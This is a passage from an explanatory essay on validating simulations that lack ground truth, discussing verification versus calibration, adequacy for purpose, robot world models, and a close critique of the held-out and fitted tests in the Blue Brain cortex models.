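# Validating simulations that lack ground truth, from brain models to AI world models

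## What it means to validate a simulation that cannot be checked directly

A computer simulation is a program that imitates a real system, called its target system, usually by computing that system's state step by step. The target system might be a storm, a piece of brain or a crowd of shoppers. Validating a simulation means checking that it represents the target system well enough for a stated use. The most direct way is to measure the target system and compare it with the simulation, as weather services can do every day. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a US National Research Council report on how to judge simulations in science and engineering, reports that 90% of official next-day forecasts of the daily high in Norman, Oklahoma, were within 6°F of the actual temperature. Forecasts that simply repeated the current day's high would have been within 14°F equally often.

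Few simulations can be checked directly, because people mostly build them to study things that they cannot measure, or can measure only at great expense or by doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that comparison with observed data is the main way to validate a simulation, but that such data are sparse in most cases where scientists run one. These simulations lack ground truth, meaning direct measurements, from the real system, of the quantity that the simulation should give.

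### Three cases

Detailed models of cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, are one example. These models, including those of the Swiss Blue Brain Project, treat each neuron as a branching electrical cable. A single neuron can require tens of thousands of differential equations, and a model can contain millions of neurons. Laboratories have measured the shapes of sample neurons, their voltage when an experimenter injects current, the number of cells per cubic millimetre, and the strength of the synapses between some types of cell. But most pieces of cortex have no connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Nobody knows exactly which ion channels sit where on a given neuron, either. Modellers fill these gaps with rules, such as placing a candidate synapse wherever the axon of one model neuron passes close to the dendrite of another, then pruning the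 candidates. The model's output cannot be compared with a complete recording, because nobody has recorded the voltage of millions of cortical cells at once.

In robotics, real trials take time and labor. A robot's policy is the rule or trained network by which it chooses its actions. Testing one on a real arm uses up robot time, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, as *ProWorld* (2026) points out. A general-purpose robot needs such tests in a huge number of combinations of objects and surroundings. Developers have therefore begun to run policies inside a world model, which is a learned model, often a video generator, that predicts what the robot will observe next, given its past observations and its action. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At step *t* the policy π receives an observation oₜ, sometimes the robot's own state sₜ (such as its joint positions),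 and an instruction *l*, and it returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, l). The world model then generates the next observation, which on a real robot would come from the physical world. The policy acts on the generated observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode, called a rollout, is over. The developers have a real first image and the results of some real trials, usually with a handful of policies, but they want to know what would have followed from a new policy's actions, and they have no record of that.

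The third case is a language model that simulates a customer. Suppose a shop wants to test an AI support agent before releasing it to the public. The testers instruct a second language model to play a customer who is in a hurry and wants a refund for a lamp that arrived broken. This simulated user writes the customer's side of the conversation, and the testers score how the agent handles the request. The shop may well have archives of real conversations, but those customers were talking to human staff or an older system. It cannot replay these conversations against the new agent, because once the agent answers differently, the customer's next recorded line no longer fits. Until the agent goes live, the shop has no measurement of how real customers would reply to it.

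### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification, calibration and validation when deciding whether to believe a program. In the National Research Council's definition, verification determines how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache's motto that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Calibration, which comes between the two, adjusts a model's parameters until its output agrees better with chosen data.

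The Council's teaching example is a ball dropped from a tower, and a variation on it shows why the three need separate checks. A falling ball obeys, to a good approximation,

m · dv/dt = mg − ½ρCAv²

where *m* is the ball's mass, *v* its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air and *A* the area of the ball's cross-section. *C* is the drag coefficient, a number that depends on shape and surface.

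Suppose the programmer computes *A* with the ball's diameter where the formula needs the radius. The area comes out four times too large, so the simulated ball falls too slowly. The programmer can find this coding error through verification, without dropping a real ball, because the equation has an exact solution. The time to fall a height *h* is (u/g) · arcosh(exp(gh/u²)), where u = √(2mg/ρCA) is the speed at which drag balances weight. The programmer sets *C* to some value, runs the program and compares its fall time with the exact one.

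If the error remains and nobody has measured *C*, then *C* is a free parameter, a number that the modeller sets by fitting. Because *C* and *A* enter the equation only as a product, the fit compensates for the error by giving a quarter of the true drag coefficient. Every fall time comes out right, so calibration hides the bug. More drops will not expose it, though a modeller who knows that *C* for a ball is around 0.5 should question a fitted value near 0.125. The fall times will be wrong if somebody later replaces the fitted number with one from a wind tunnel.

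A simulation can also fail because its equation is wrong, even if the code solves that equation perfectly. Suppose the modeller assumes that drag grows in proportion to speed, when it really grows with the square of speed. A basketball with a mass of 0.62 kg, a diameter of 24 cm and a true drag coefficient *C* of 0.5 falls 60 metres in 4.29 seconds. If the modeller fits the wrong law to that single drop, the predicted times for 20 and 40 metres are off by less than 0.1 seconds, the timing error that the National Research Council assumes in its example. For 100 metres, the fitted law predicts 5.92 seconds, but the real ball takes 6.21. Nobody in the Council's example could have seen this error, because the imaginary tower is 60 metres high and the question is about a fall from 100. The Council uses the term "model discrepancy" for a difference that remains even at the best parameter settings.

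The philosopher Eric Winsberg, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions whether verification and validation can be separated so cleanly. He observes that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel the errors of the numerical method. Such equations are not "right" on their own, so it is hard to say what it would mean to verify and validate them separately. The objection has some force for learned simulators too. Nobody wrote down equations of motion for a video world model, so verification is limited to simpler checks, such as confirming that the action the policy chose is the one that reached the network, and confidence in the model depends almost entirely on validation.

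What validation can deliver is also less than the word suggests. The National Research Council concluded that a simple declaration that a model is "validated" cannot be justified. A proper statement names the quantity, the accuracy, and the conditions for which it holds, since a model can be excellent for the average stress in a machine part and poor for the maximum. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, treat the matter as a slow build-up of trust, and write the effect of one test as

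V′/V = F(p, q; c)

Here *V* is the trust in the model before the test and *V′* the trust after it. The grade *p* records how well the model's prediction fitted the new observation, *q* is the likelihood that some other conceivable model fits the same data, and *c* measures how far the test probes something new. Trust rises if *F* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Repeating an old experiment ideally just enlarges the sample. Experts have to set *c* by judgment, and they will differ, so the formula is more a way of keeping track of trust than a measurement of it, as its inventors more or less concede. But it shows why a good fit alone is weak evidence, since it also matters what else would have fitted and whether the test was new.

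### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020), in the philosophy of science paper *Model Evaluation*, argues that validation should test whether a model is adequate for a given purpose. She starts from a well-known 1994 argument that models of natural systems cannot be validated at all, because those systems are never closed. She agrees that it makes little sense to confirm a model as true, since its makers usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false, but she holds that it is still sensible to ask whether the model is adequate for its purpose.

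Parker defines adequacy in two senses. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context of use, which includes the user, the method and the circumstances, if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near, used to predict whether the water at particular places on the US coast will pass a danger level within 48 hours. The context is forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, working by their usual method, with the power on and in a climate like today's. If the climate changes, the same code may stop being adequate.

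Robot testing shows that a simulation can be good enough for one use but not for another. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran three robot policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, on a real robot and in two world models. Both world models tended to make the tasks easier than they really were, but one tracked the differences between the policies better, as measured by the Pearson correlation (how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line). Each policy had only five real rollouts per task, so even the real order is uncertain, and the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. But the same problem can arise in other simulations. Suppose three policies really succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, and a simulator gives 50, 65 and 80 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, and a developer who wants to know which policy is best gets the right answer.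 But a developer who wants to know which policies succeed at least half the time would approve all three, when only the third really does.

Even the claim that a simulator ranks policies correctly depends on context. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states. In Parker's terms, the set of policies is part of the circumstances of use.

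Sometimes we can tell whether a model is adequate from how it is built. A climate model whose ocean is a motionless slab, for example, cannot show how ocean currents will change, however well it does elsewhere. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from testing the model directly on a sample of its intended uses, but Parker thinks this is often undesirable or impossible. Testing a model of reactor fallout this way would mean waiting for a reactor to leak. Modellers then rely on indirect tests, such as checking the model against the spread of another material at another site. If that site is flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success there may be only weak support for the model.

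One objection is that this is too demanding, and that evaluators will very often be unable to say whether a model is adequate. Parker replies that they can try an easier purpose that is still worthwhile, such as showing what could happen instead of predicting what will. That seems right, but anyone who settles for the easier purpose has to stop using the model for the harder one.

### What an agreement can be about

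"The simulation agrees with the data" can mean at least four things.

Validation may test single components. It can check whether a simulated neuron fires as a recorded one does when it receives the same current, whether a generated video frame matches the real next frame, or whether a message from a simulated user reads like a customer's. Such tests are the easiest to run, and in engineering the limits can be set beforehand, say a deviation of at most 5 percent. But a simulation can fail even if every component passes. When a model generates a video, each frame becomes an input to the next, so small errors can grow. Conversely, a large error in one component may do no harm if another component reliably offsets it.

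A simulation can also match the real system on summary statistics, such as the average firing rate of a patch of cortex, the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds, or the typical length of a conversation. These are closer to what users want, but each reduces many events to one number, so a simulation can produce the right average from the wrong events.

Responses to interventions are harder to match, because a record of the system left alone may not show how it would respond. An intervention is a change someone makes from outside the system, such as silencing a class of neurons or having the support agent refuse a refund. Parker describes a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands whose makers altered the simulated dikes and checked whether flood damage fell by a plausible amount. Experts and local stakeholders judged what was plausible, so the model agreed with opinion, which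 is weaker evidence than a measured flood. Trying out a new robot policy is also an intervention, since the new policy will choose actions that no earlier policy chose in the same situation.

The last thing to check is the decisions people base on the output, such as which policy to put on the robot or which support agent to release. *GigaWorld-1* measures this for a set of policies by correlating their success rates in the world model with their real ones. As with the three policies above, a decision can be right even if every number behind it is wrong. But when the options are close, small errors can lead to the wrong choice. If two policies really succeed 72 and 70 percent of the time, a simulator that underestimates the first by two points and overestimates the second by two will rank the worse one first.

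## Data used to build a model and data used to test it: the Blue Brain cortex simulations

A measurement used to set a parameter cannot also test it, as the fitted drag coefficient of the falling ball showed. A test needs held-out data, meaning data that were not used to build, calibrate or select the simulation. It is easy to see which data are held out when a model has one free parameter, but harder with a model of brain tissue, because modellers combine results from many laboratories, and recordings are so scarce that they often want to use the same ones twice.

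Two Blue Brain Project models of rat cortex illustrate the problem well. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of a small block of tissue with about 31,000 neurons. A later eLife paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker, Pokorny and colleagues), describes a successor with 4.2 million.

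### From a few thousand recordings to 37 million synapses

The 2015 model represents part of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, in two-week-old rats. The team started with the shapes of neurons. They had recorded and stained more than 14,000 cells in brain slices. Experts could classify 2,052 of these by shape, into 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Slicing cuts branches off, so an algorithm regrew the missing ends. A second algorithm made extra neurons by copying the traced ones with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

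To decide how many neurons to place and where, the team next measured the thickness of the cortical layers in six animals and counted cells in stained tissue. The counts gave about 108,700 neurons per cubic millimetre. To set the width of the block, the team placed model neurons in wider and wider cylinders until the density of dendrites at the centre stopped rising, at a radius of 210 micrometres. The resulting volume, 0.29 cubic millimetres, holds about 31,000 neurons. About 87% are excitatory, meaning that they make other neurons more likely to fire, and the rest are inhibitory. Within each group, the share of each type follows its share among the 2,052 classified cells. A program then placed at each position a traced or copied neuron whose branches suited that depth.

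Once the neurons were in place, the program found about 638 million candidate synapses. Real tissue has far fewer, so the program pruned most of them. It removed some at random, then connections between neurons that shared too few contacts, and finally more whole connections at random. It based the pruning on measurements, including the spacing of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses sit. About 37 million synapses remained, or one candidate in seventeen.

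To make the model neurons fire, the team used recordings from more than 3,900 cells injected with current and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns. An optimisation algorithm then spread 13 kinds of ion channel over a model neuron and searched for the densities that best reproduced features such as the height, width and frequency of the spikes. The team copied the successful densities to other neurons of the same type.

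The largest gap in the data was the strength of the synapses. The model contains 1,941 types of connection, and for the vast majority nobody had measured the conductance, which determines how much current a synapse lets through. When the team used the published values, the simulated voltage responses were smaller than the measured ones. The team concluded that the experiments had underestimated excitatory conductances about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold, and raised the values until the responses matched. It then averaged the corrected values within broad classes, such as excitatory synapses onto inhibitory cells, and used the averages for all the unmeasured connections.

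The team estimated that another 147 million synapses in the block, 80% of the total, come from neurons outside it. The simulations replace these synapses with a steady current into each cell body, and some experiments add fibres from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex.

### What "without parameter tuning" rested on

Markram and colleagues say that their simulations reproduce "an array of in vitro and in vivo experiments without parameter tuning" (experiments in slices and in living animals) and that they validated the model on many datasets "not used in the reconstruction". Both statements are true of only some of the checks. In the table, "built in" means that the measured values went into the model as inputs or construction rules, and "fitted" means that the team adjusted or selected parts of the model until they matched the measurements.

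| Level | Comparison | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Neurons per layer, share of each type | Match by construction | Built in |
| Cell | Spike height, width and frequency under injected current | Match after optimisation | Fitted |
| Cell | Responses to current patterns left out of the optimisation | About 40% of candidate neurons accepted | Fitted, by selection |
| Cell | Fading of synaptic signals along dendrites | Good in basal dendrites, too strong in apical ones | Held out |
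| Cell | Marker proteins in stained sections | r = 0.65 | Held out |
| Synapse | Bouton spacing, synapses per connection | Match after pruning | Built in |
| Synapse | Total synapses in the block | 184 million, against 182 million from electron microscopy | Held out |
| Synapse | Voltage response, nine connection types | r = 0.9 | Fitted |
| Synapse | Voltage response, ten other connection types | r = 0.6 | Held out |
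| Synapse | Variability of the response | r = 0.8 | Partly held out |
| Network | Slices at low calcium | Bursts give way to irregular firing, as predicted | Held out |
| Network | Four findings from living animals | Qualitative agreement | Held out, at a chosen setting |

The current patterns left out of the optimisation were at first a fair test of the candidate neurons, and most failed it. The team then kept only the neurons that passed. This is sensible engineering, but the patterns no longer count as held-out data, because the surviving neurons were selected for matching them. The paper also calls its comparison of variability in synaptic responses independent, but it is only partly so, because the team also used two of the three studies behind it to help decide which connections received which dynamics.

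Some of the held-out checks test less than they seem to. The total number of synapses agrees with electron microscopy to about 1%, but this match mainly supports the length of the dendrites and the assumed density of synapses along them, rather than the wiring algorithm. The team calculated the total by adding the 37 million internal synapses to the number of outside ones that would fit in the remaining space on the dendrites. If the algorithm had produced 10 million fewer excitatory synapses, there would have been room for about 10 million more from outside, and the total would hardly have changed.

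The protein markers are a better test of the mix of cell types. Different types of inhibitory neurons contain different marker proteins. The team used gene-expression data to assign markers to its model neurons, counted the "stained" model cells at each depth, and compared the counts with real stained sections. This comparison would probably have revealed a serious error in the numbers or positions of the cells. However, the correlation of 0.65 excludes two of the seven markers, calretinin and cholecystokinin.

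In the long apical dendrites, simulated signals faded over a characteristic distance of 174 micrometres, compared with 273 in published recordings. The team attributed the difference to age, because the recordings came from adult rats, whose apical dendrites are thicker. When the team gave model neurons dendrites of adult thickness, the results came closer to the recordings.

At the network level, Markram and colleagues describe a "zero tweak" strategy for the comparisons with living animals. This is true in the narrow sense that nobody changed a synapse or an ion channel to match a published result. But a simulation also needs settings for the conditions in which it runs, and this model's behaviour depends largely on one of them, the concentration of calcium outside the cells. Calcium affects how reliably synapses release their transmitter. When it is high, the simulated neurons fire together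 in slow bursts, and when it is low, they fire irregularly. The switch is sharp and occurs at a concentration between 1.23 and 1.31 millimoles per litre (mM), depending on which animal's measurements went into the model.

The team compared the simulation with living animals only near this transition. At 1.25 mM calcium, trios of simulated neurons fired in precisely timed sequences like those that other researchers had recorded, and at lower calcium the sequences disappeared. The team cites a range of 0.9 to 1.1 mM in the living brain, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. It treats the dependence on calcium as a prediction that the findings in living animals also appear only near such a transition. The team may be right, but a match at a chosen setting is weaker evidence than a match at a setting fixed by measurement.

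The calcium experiment in slices deserves more weight. In the simulation, slow bursts changed to irregular firing when calcium fell from the level common in slice experiments to one closer to that of the living brain. The team then recorded from real slices with an electrode array and saw the same change. The model could not have been fitted to these recordings because they were made after the simulation. The agreement is only qualitative, though, and does not show that the transition happens at the same calcium concentration in real tissue as in the model.

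### A rule against refitting

The successor model covers eight areas of the rat's somatosensory cortex but leaves out the barrel cortex, which serves the whiskers. It has 13.2 billion synapses, about 4.1 billion of them from longer connections that also link the areas. Isbister and colleagues built it using a rule they call "compartmentalization of parameters", which means that a parameter set at one biological level stays fixed at higher levels. For example, they fit the conductance of a synapse to voltage responses in slices and do not adjust it later to make the whole network fire at the right rate.

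Suppose layer 5 of a simulated cortex fires too often. A modeller could weaken its synapses until the rate is right, but the weaker synapses might then be compensating for an error somewhere else. The Allen Institute in Seattle adjusted internal connection strengths to match recorded firing rates in its model of mouse visual cortex. The Blue Brain rule excludes this kind of adjustment, so a fault at the network level stays visible.

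The team did not follow the rule everywhere. It had no measured conductance for one pathway from the thalamus to layer 5, and would normally have used the mean of the values for two similar pathways. It used the larger value instead because of the firing rates in a later network simulation. It also reshaped the first stretch of the axon in some neurons so that they could handle the large currents of a busy network, and confirmed that these neurons still passed their single-cell tests. Both changes are small for a model of this size, but in each the team used network behavior to adjust the model at the cell level.

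The team's first network simulations produced no activity at all, because the model lacked input from the rest of the brain. Most of the tests use a block of seven columns with about 210,000 neurons, 5% of the full model. By the team's estimate, the synapses missing from this block outnumber the internal ones by about seven to one. In their place, each cell body receives a fluctuating conductance *g*:

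dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D · χ(t), with D = 2σ²/τ

Here *g*₀ is the mean, σ the size of the fluctuations, τ the time over which they fade and χ(t) random noise. The team divides the neurons into nine populations by layer and by whether they are excitatory or inhibitory. Separate values of *g*₀ and σ for each population would give 18 free parameters. The team instead uses the same ratio of σ to *g*₀ for all nine, which leaves one input strength per population plus the shared ratio, or ten parameters in total.

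Three further settings, the "meta-parameters", represent quantities that experiments have not settled. They are the calcium concentration (1.05 to 1.1 mM), the noise ratio (0.2 to 0.4), and P_FR, the fraction of the recorded firing rates at which the model should fire (0.1 to 1). For each combination, an algorithm searches for the nine input strengths that produce the target rates. It first measures how disconnected neurons respond to input, then connects them, measures how much the rates change, and corrects the input. The first search took five rounds of ten simulations, each covering 6.5 seconds of activity.

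| Level | Comparison | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Electrical features of the 11 firing types | Match after optimisation and removal of outliers | Fitted |
| Cell | Fading of signals along layer 5 dendrites | Match | Partly held out |
| Synapse | Size of voltage response | r = 0.99, n = 27 | Fitted |
| Synapse | Variability of voltage response | r = 0.63, n = 10 | Fitted |
| Synapse | Frequency of spontaneous small currents | r = 0.92, n = 5 | Fitted |
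| Synapse | Relative strength of thalamic inputs | Mixed | Held out |
| Network | Timing of thalamic spikes | Drawn from recordings | Built in |
| Network | Spontaneous firing rates | Match at the chosen fraction | Fitted |
| Network | Outside input against estimated missing synapses | Strong correlation | Held out |
| Network | Timing of responses to a whisker flick | 21 of 72 combinations pass | Fitted, by selection |
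| Network | Size of responses across populations | Close, with some deviations | Mostly held out |
| Network | Three further laboratory experiments | Broad agreement | Partly held out |

### Is a correlation of 0.99 a test?

The correlation of 0.99 between simulated and measured synaptic responses looks like the best result in the table, but Isbister and colleagues tested the model against recordings they had also used to tune it. For each type of connection with slice data, they simulated 50 pairs of neurons, made the first neuron of each pair fire 35 times, and measured the voltage response in the second. They compared the mean and variability of the responses with the recordings, then adjusted the conductance and the number of transmitter packets ready for release to make the simulation match. They write that they reused all the sources behind the synaptic parameters for validation because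 such recordings are sparse.

So the 27 comparisons are not independent of the fitting. The correlation of 0.99 shows that the adjustment worked, which is closer to verification than to validation. It is still worth reporting, because a poor result would have meant that no setting could reproduce the data. Something similar may have happened with the variability, where the correlation is only 0.63 even though the team fitted it too, and some synapses reached the lower limit of a single packet.

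In the 2015 model, the correlation was 0.9 for the connections used in fitting and 0.6 for ten that were not. With only ten points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89 around the 0.6, so the true relation might be strong or almost absent. The team fitted the newer model to all the paired-recording sources from 2015, apparently including those that had served as the test. This probably improved the model, but it meant that those data could no longer provide an independent test. The team could have tested the model and still used all the data by leaving out one connection type at a time, predicting its strength from similar connections, and restoring it for the final fit.

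One synaptic check of the newer model does use data that were not used to build it. Another laboratory had stimulated bundles of thalamic fibres with light and compared the responses of different cell types. Judged against these data, the model's input from one part of the thalamus to a class of inhibitory cells in layer 6 appears too strong, and its input from another part to excitatory cells in layer 5 appears too weak. The model had matched the earlier data on the layer 6 inhibitory cells, to which it was fitted, so the apparent error there showed up only in the new comparison.

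### Five recreated experiments

The team recreated five published experiments and used two of them for calibration. In one, researchers had flicked single whiskers of anaesthetised rats, and in the other, awake mice had touched objects with their whiskers. To imitate a flick, the team made 5, 10 or 15% of the thalamic fibres to the central column fire. Combining these percentages with the values of the three meta-parameters gave 72 combinations.

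A combination passed the first screen if each population responded at most 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, fell to half its peak at most 10 milliseconds late and to a quarter at most 40 milliseconds late, and did not become active again afterwards. Layer 1 was exempt because it hardly responded and the team had no recording to compare it with. Twenty-one combinations passed. The timing limits excluded only late responses, so a response that came too early would also have passed.

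The team reports "millisecond-precise" responses, but its later results cover only the 21 combinations that passed selection, which would have excluded any with badly timed responses. The timing also partly reflects the input, since the thalamic spike times came from recordings. In the published peer reviews of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, one reviewer remarks that latency probably depends largely on distance and the number of synapses.

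The screen did not use the size of the responses, so response size is a better test. Its overall level is easy to match, because changing the meta-parameters or the share of active fibres mostly scales all the responses together. The pattern across populations is harder to match. The simulated inhibitory cells match the recordings closely, while the excitatory cells respond slightly too strongly in layers 2 and 3 and slightly too weakly in layers 4 and 5.

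The team used the same settings for the other three experiments, with calcium at 1.05 mM, a noise ratio of 0.4 and a P_FR of 0.3. The first was based on a study by Varani and colleagues, who used light to silence excitatory cells in layer 4 of the mouse cortex during whisker stimulation and found that the responses of cells in layers 2 and 3 changed. The team set the strength of the simulated light so that it lowered the voltage of the layer 4 cells by about 10 millivolts, as in the animals. The simulated responses in layers 2 and 3 then shrank without further adjustment. These responses test the model because, unlike the voltage change in layer 4, they were not fitted to the animal data.

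Shapiro and colleagues showed mice striped patterns and activated inhibitory cells in their visual cortex. Since the model has no visual system, the Blue Brain team ran 45 simulations to find an input that gave a response curve like the one in the mice, which rises and then levels off as contrast increases. Because the input was chosen to reproduce this curve, only the change in the curve when the inhibitory cells are activated can count as a test. That change mostly agreed with the one in the mice, but one class of inhibitory cells that had responded reliably to contrast in the mice did not do so in the model.

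The last study, by Prince and colleagues, measured in brain slices how inhibitory cells pick up signals from ten excitatory ones. The Blue Brain team instead simulated the conditions of a living brain and said it expected substantially different results. It found almost no signal with ten cells and a clear one with a thousand. This is useful as a prediction for a future experiment, but it can hardly count as a reproduction of the old one.

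### The unknown recording bias

Firing rates are the hardest case. Most recordings in living animals come from electrodes outside the cells, and software called a spike sorter assigns each detected spike to a neuron. This method easily detects large and active neurons but may miss neurons that rarely fire, so the average rate comes out too high by an unknown amount. Isbister and colleagues cite rates of 0.8 to 1.5 spikes per second from such electrodes in barrel cortex, and 0.05 to 0.15 from pipettes that record single cells.

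The fraction P_FR stands for this bias. If *V* is the list of recorded rates for the nine populations, the algorithm aims for the rates

C = P_FR · V

Suppose electrodes record 5 spikes per second for some population. If P_FR is 1, the algorithm adjusts the outside input until the model fires at 5, and if P_FR is 0.3, until it fires at 1.5. Either way, the model agrees with the recording, given the assumed bias. Because nine strengths can be adjusted to match nine targets, this agreement is almost no evidence about the rest of the model. The paper nevertheless lists the reproduction of firing rates, or of a specified proportion of them, among its validations.

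Combinations commonly passed the whisker screen when P_FR was between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers interpret this as a prediction of the true rates, with 0.3 in the middle of the range. It would be circular to argue that the model is right because its rates match after a correction for bias, and that the correction is right because the model supports it.

But part of the argument is not circular. The algorithm used only spontaneous activity to set the input, so the whisker responses could have been wrong at every value of P_FR, or right only near 1. Independently of this model, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2006 that the fraction was about 0.1 to 0.3. Their range overlaps with the model's, which is evidence, though not very precise, because 0.3 is the middle of the model's range and the upper end of theirs.

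A third estimate, also near 0.3, is less independent because it relies on simulated cells from the model whose rates are in question. The team placed virtual electrodes in that model, at this same setting, and ran a spike sorter on the simulated signals. The resulting rates were distributed much like those in real recordings. This shows that the account is consistent, because a cortex that fired so rarely would yield roughly the observed rates when recorded this way.

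An error in the model could also produce a low P_FR. The combinations that passed the screen had only weakly synchronised spontaneous activity. If the simulated neurons excite one another too strongly, the network will synchronise at firing rates that a real cortex sustains without synchronising, and combinations with low rates will be more likely to pass whether or not the recordings are biased. The algorithm also assumes the same bias for all nine populations, which is doubtful because the bias favours large and active cells, and the populations differ in cell size and activity.

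In the full model, the preferred value of 0.3 made the whole network fire in bursts, which one reviewer likened to epilepsy. The highest stable value was 0.25, at which the more active regions fired at 30 to 35% of the recorded rates. The modelers take this as a further prediction, that the real cortex could not sustain higher rates without bursting. But they had kept the outside input calibrated for the seven columns, although the longer connections gave each neuron an average of 45% more internal synapses. Too much total input might explain the bursts just as well.

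A second reviewer pointed to recordings that would allow a more direct test. O'Connor and colleagues published them in 2010, from more than 100 neurons across the layers of mouse barrel cortex. They recorded with pipettes attached to individual cells, so whether a cell was sampled did not depend on how active it was. A modeller could set the firing rates from data like these and use the whisker responses only for testing. The authors replied that they would take up the suggestion in a future model of mouse barrel cortex.

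### What critics said, and what the modellers replied

The same reviewers raised a more basic problem. Most of the network tests use data on whiskers, and one uses data on vision, but the model represents the part of somatosensory cortex that does not serve the whiskers. The authors agreed that this is a weakness but said they knew of no similar data for the right areas. They added that barrel cortex, which serves the whiskers, is a well-studied example of how cortex handles simple stimuli. The tests can thus support the model as a representation of rodent sensory cortex in general, but they provide little evidence about what is peculiar to the eight areas it is supposed to represent. Much of the data used to build the model also came from barrel cortex, so matching test data from there is less surprising than matching data from elsewhere would be.

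A reviewer also wanted to see raw firing rates and complained of "highly processed, normalized metrics". The authors added plots and videos, but in the next round the reviewer noted that most of these still showed rates divided by their own maximum, which "sort of defeats the purpose". The authors use ratios because a recording bias cancels out if it is the same before and after a stimulus. But the absolute rate is what is in doubt here, and two responses that differ tenfold in spikes per second can look identical after such scaling. The reviewer finally concluded that the limitations "mostly remain" but that the paper now describes them much better.

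The wider dispute over such models predates both papers. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, had also won European Union funding for the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds eventually signed. They warned that the programme was too narrow and might well miss its goals, though the letter was mainly about funding and governance. That year Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent published a comment in Nature titled "Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?" They objected, among other things, to plans to cut back experimental and cognitive neuroscience. Such cuts matter for validation because those fields measure what brains do. Without them, a project can check its cells and synapses but has little data for checking how its circuits function.

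Chris Eliasmith, whose own, much simpler brain model performs tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, has criticised the Blue Brain model as too complex for what it captures. Markram and colleagues argue that models without this detail have not been able to explain why cortex has so many kinds of cell and synapse. A complex model is not necessarily easy to fit to any data, and the rule against refitting leaves only ten free parameters at the network level. Eliasmith's criticism is harder to answer if he means that much of the detail contributes nothing to the results. One could check this by repeating the network tests with simplified neurons to see which fail, but neither paper reports such a comparison among its main results.

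eLife's editors called the results solid but noted that the authors could probably have obtained them with "a much smaller portion of the model". One reviewer added that only one figure dealt with the whole model. The authors replied that they had to get single columns right before the full model could run stably, and that their main aim was to publish a well-described model for others to use. A few results, such as the spread of activity from one area to another, do need the larger model, but they have the least data to test them. In the simulation, for instance, the response of the main downstream area stayed within layer 6. When a reviewer asked whether this happens in animals, the authors knew of no data to confirm it.

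The model is easier to defend as a shared resource. The team has released the full model, the seven-column version and the simulation tools, along with lists of the model's assumptions and predictions that laboratories could test. Several follow-up studies already use the model, many of them by members of the same team. Its parts correspond to real cells and synapses, so almost any new measurement of cortex can be compared with it. Outsiders can also run the held-out tests that its makers did not. The reviewers, including the most critical one, valued the model as a shared resource.

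The team made one such revision itself after an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex showed that some inhibitory cells have target preferences that the original wiring rules could not explain. It built a second version of the connectome that follows the new rules. With the old outside input, the rewired network no longer fired at the target rates, so the team reran the calibration and found new input strengths that restored them. Both versions now fire at about the same rates, so those rates cannot show which wiring is closer to the real one.

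## Different mechanisms that fit the same data

The two Blue Brain connectomes that fire at the same rates are an example of underdetermination, the situation in which several different mechanisms fit the available data equally well. It can arise in very simple models. Suppose one neuron connects to another through *n* synapses, each with a conductance *g*, and an experimenter can measure only the total conductance

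G = n · g

If *G* is 6 nanosiemens (nS), models with three synapses of 2 nS, six of 1 nS, or twelve of 0.5 nS all fit perfectly. The fit determines the total conductance exactly, but not the number of synapses or the conductance of each.

Measurement noise is a separate problem that would make *G* itself uncertain, say between 5.5 and 6.5 nS. The experimenter could narrow that range by repeating the measurement, but no number of repetitions would narrow the range of possible values for *n* or *g*.

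Underdetermination also differs from overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom fits the noise in one dataset and then predicts held-out data of the same kind poorly. All three synapse models would predict the next measurement of *G* correctly, so held-out measurements of *G* cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ only under a new intervention, such as a drug that blocks three of the synapses. The first model then predicts no remaining conductance, the second 3 nS and the third 4.5 nS.

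### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) looked for this ambiguity in a well-studied circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts in three phases. They reduced it to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could take one of five or six strengths from 0 to 100 nS. The pacemaker and LP each came in five versions with different ion channel densities, and PY came in six. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

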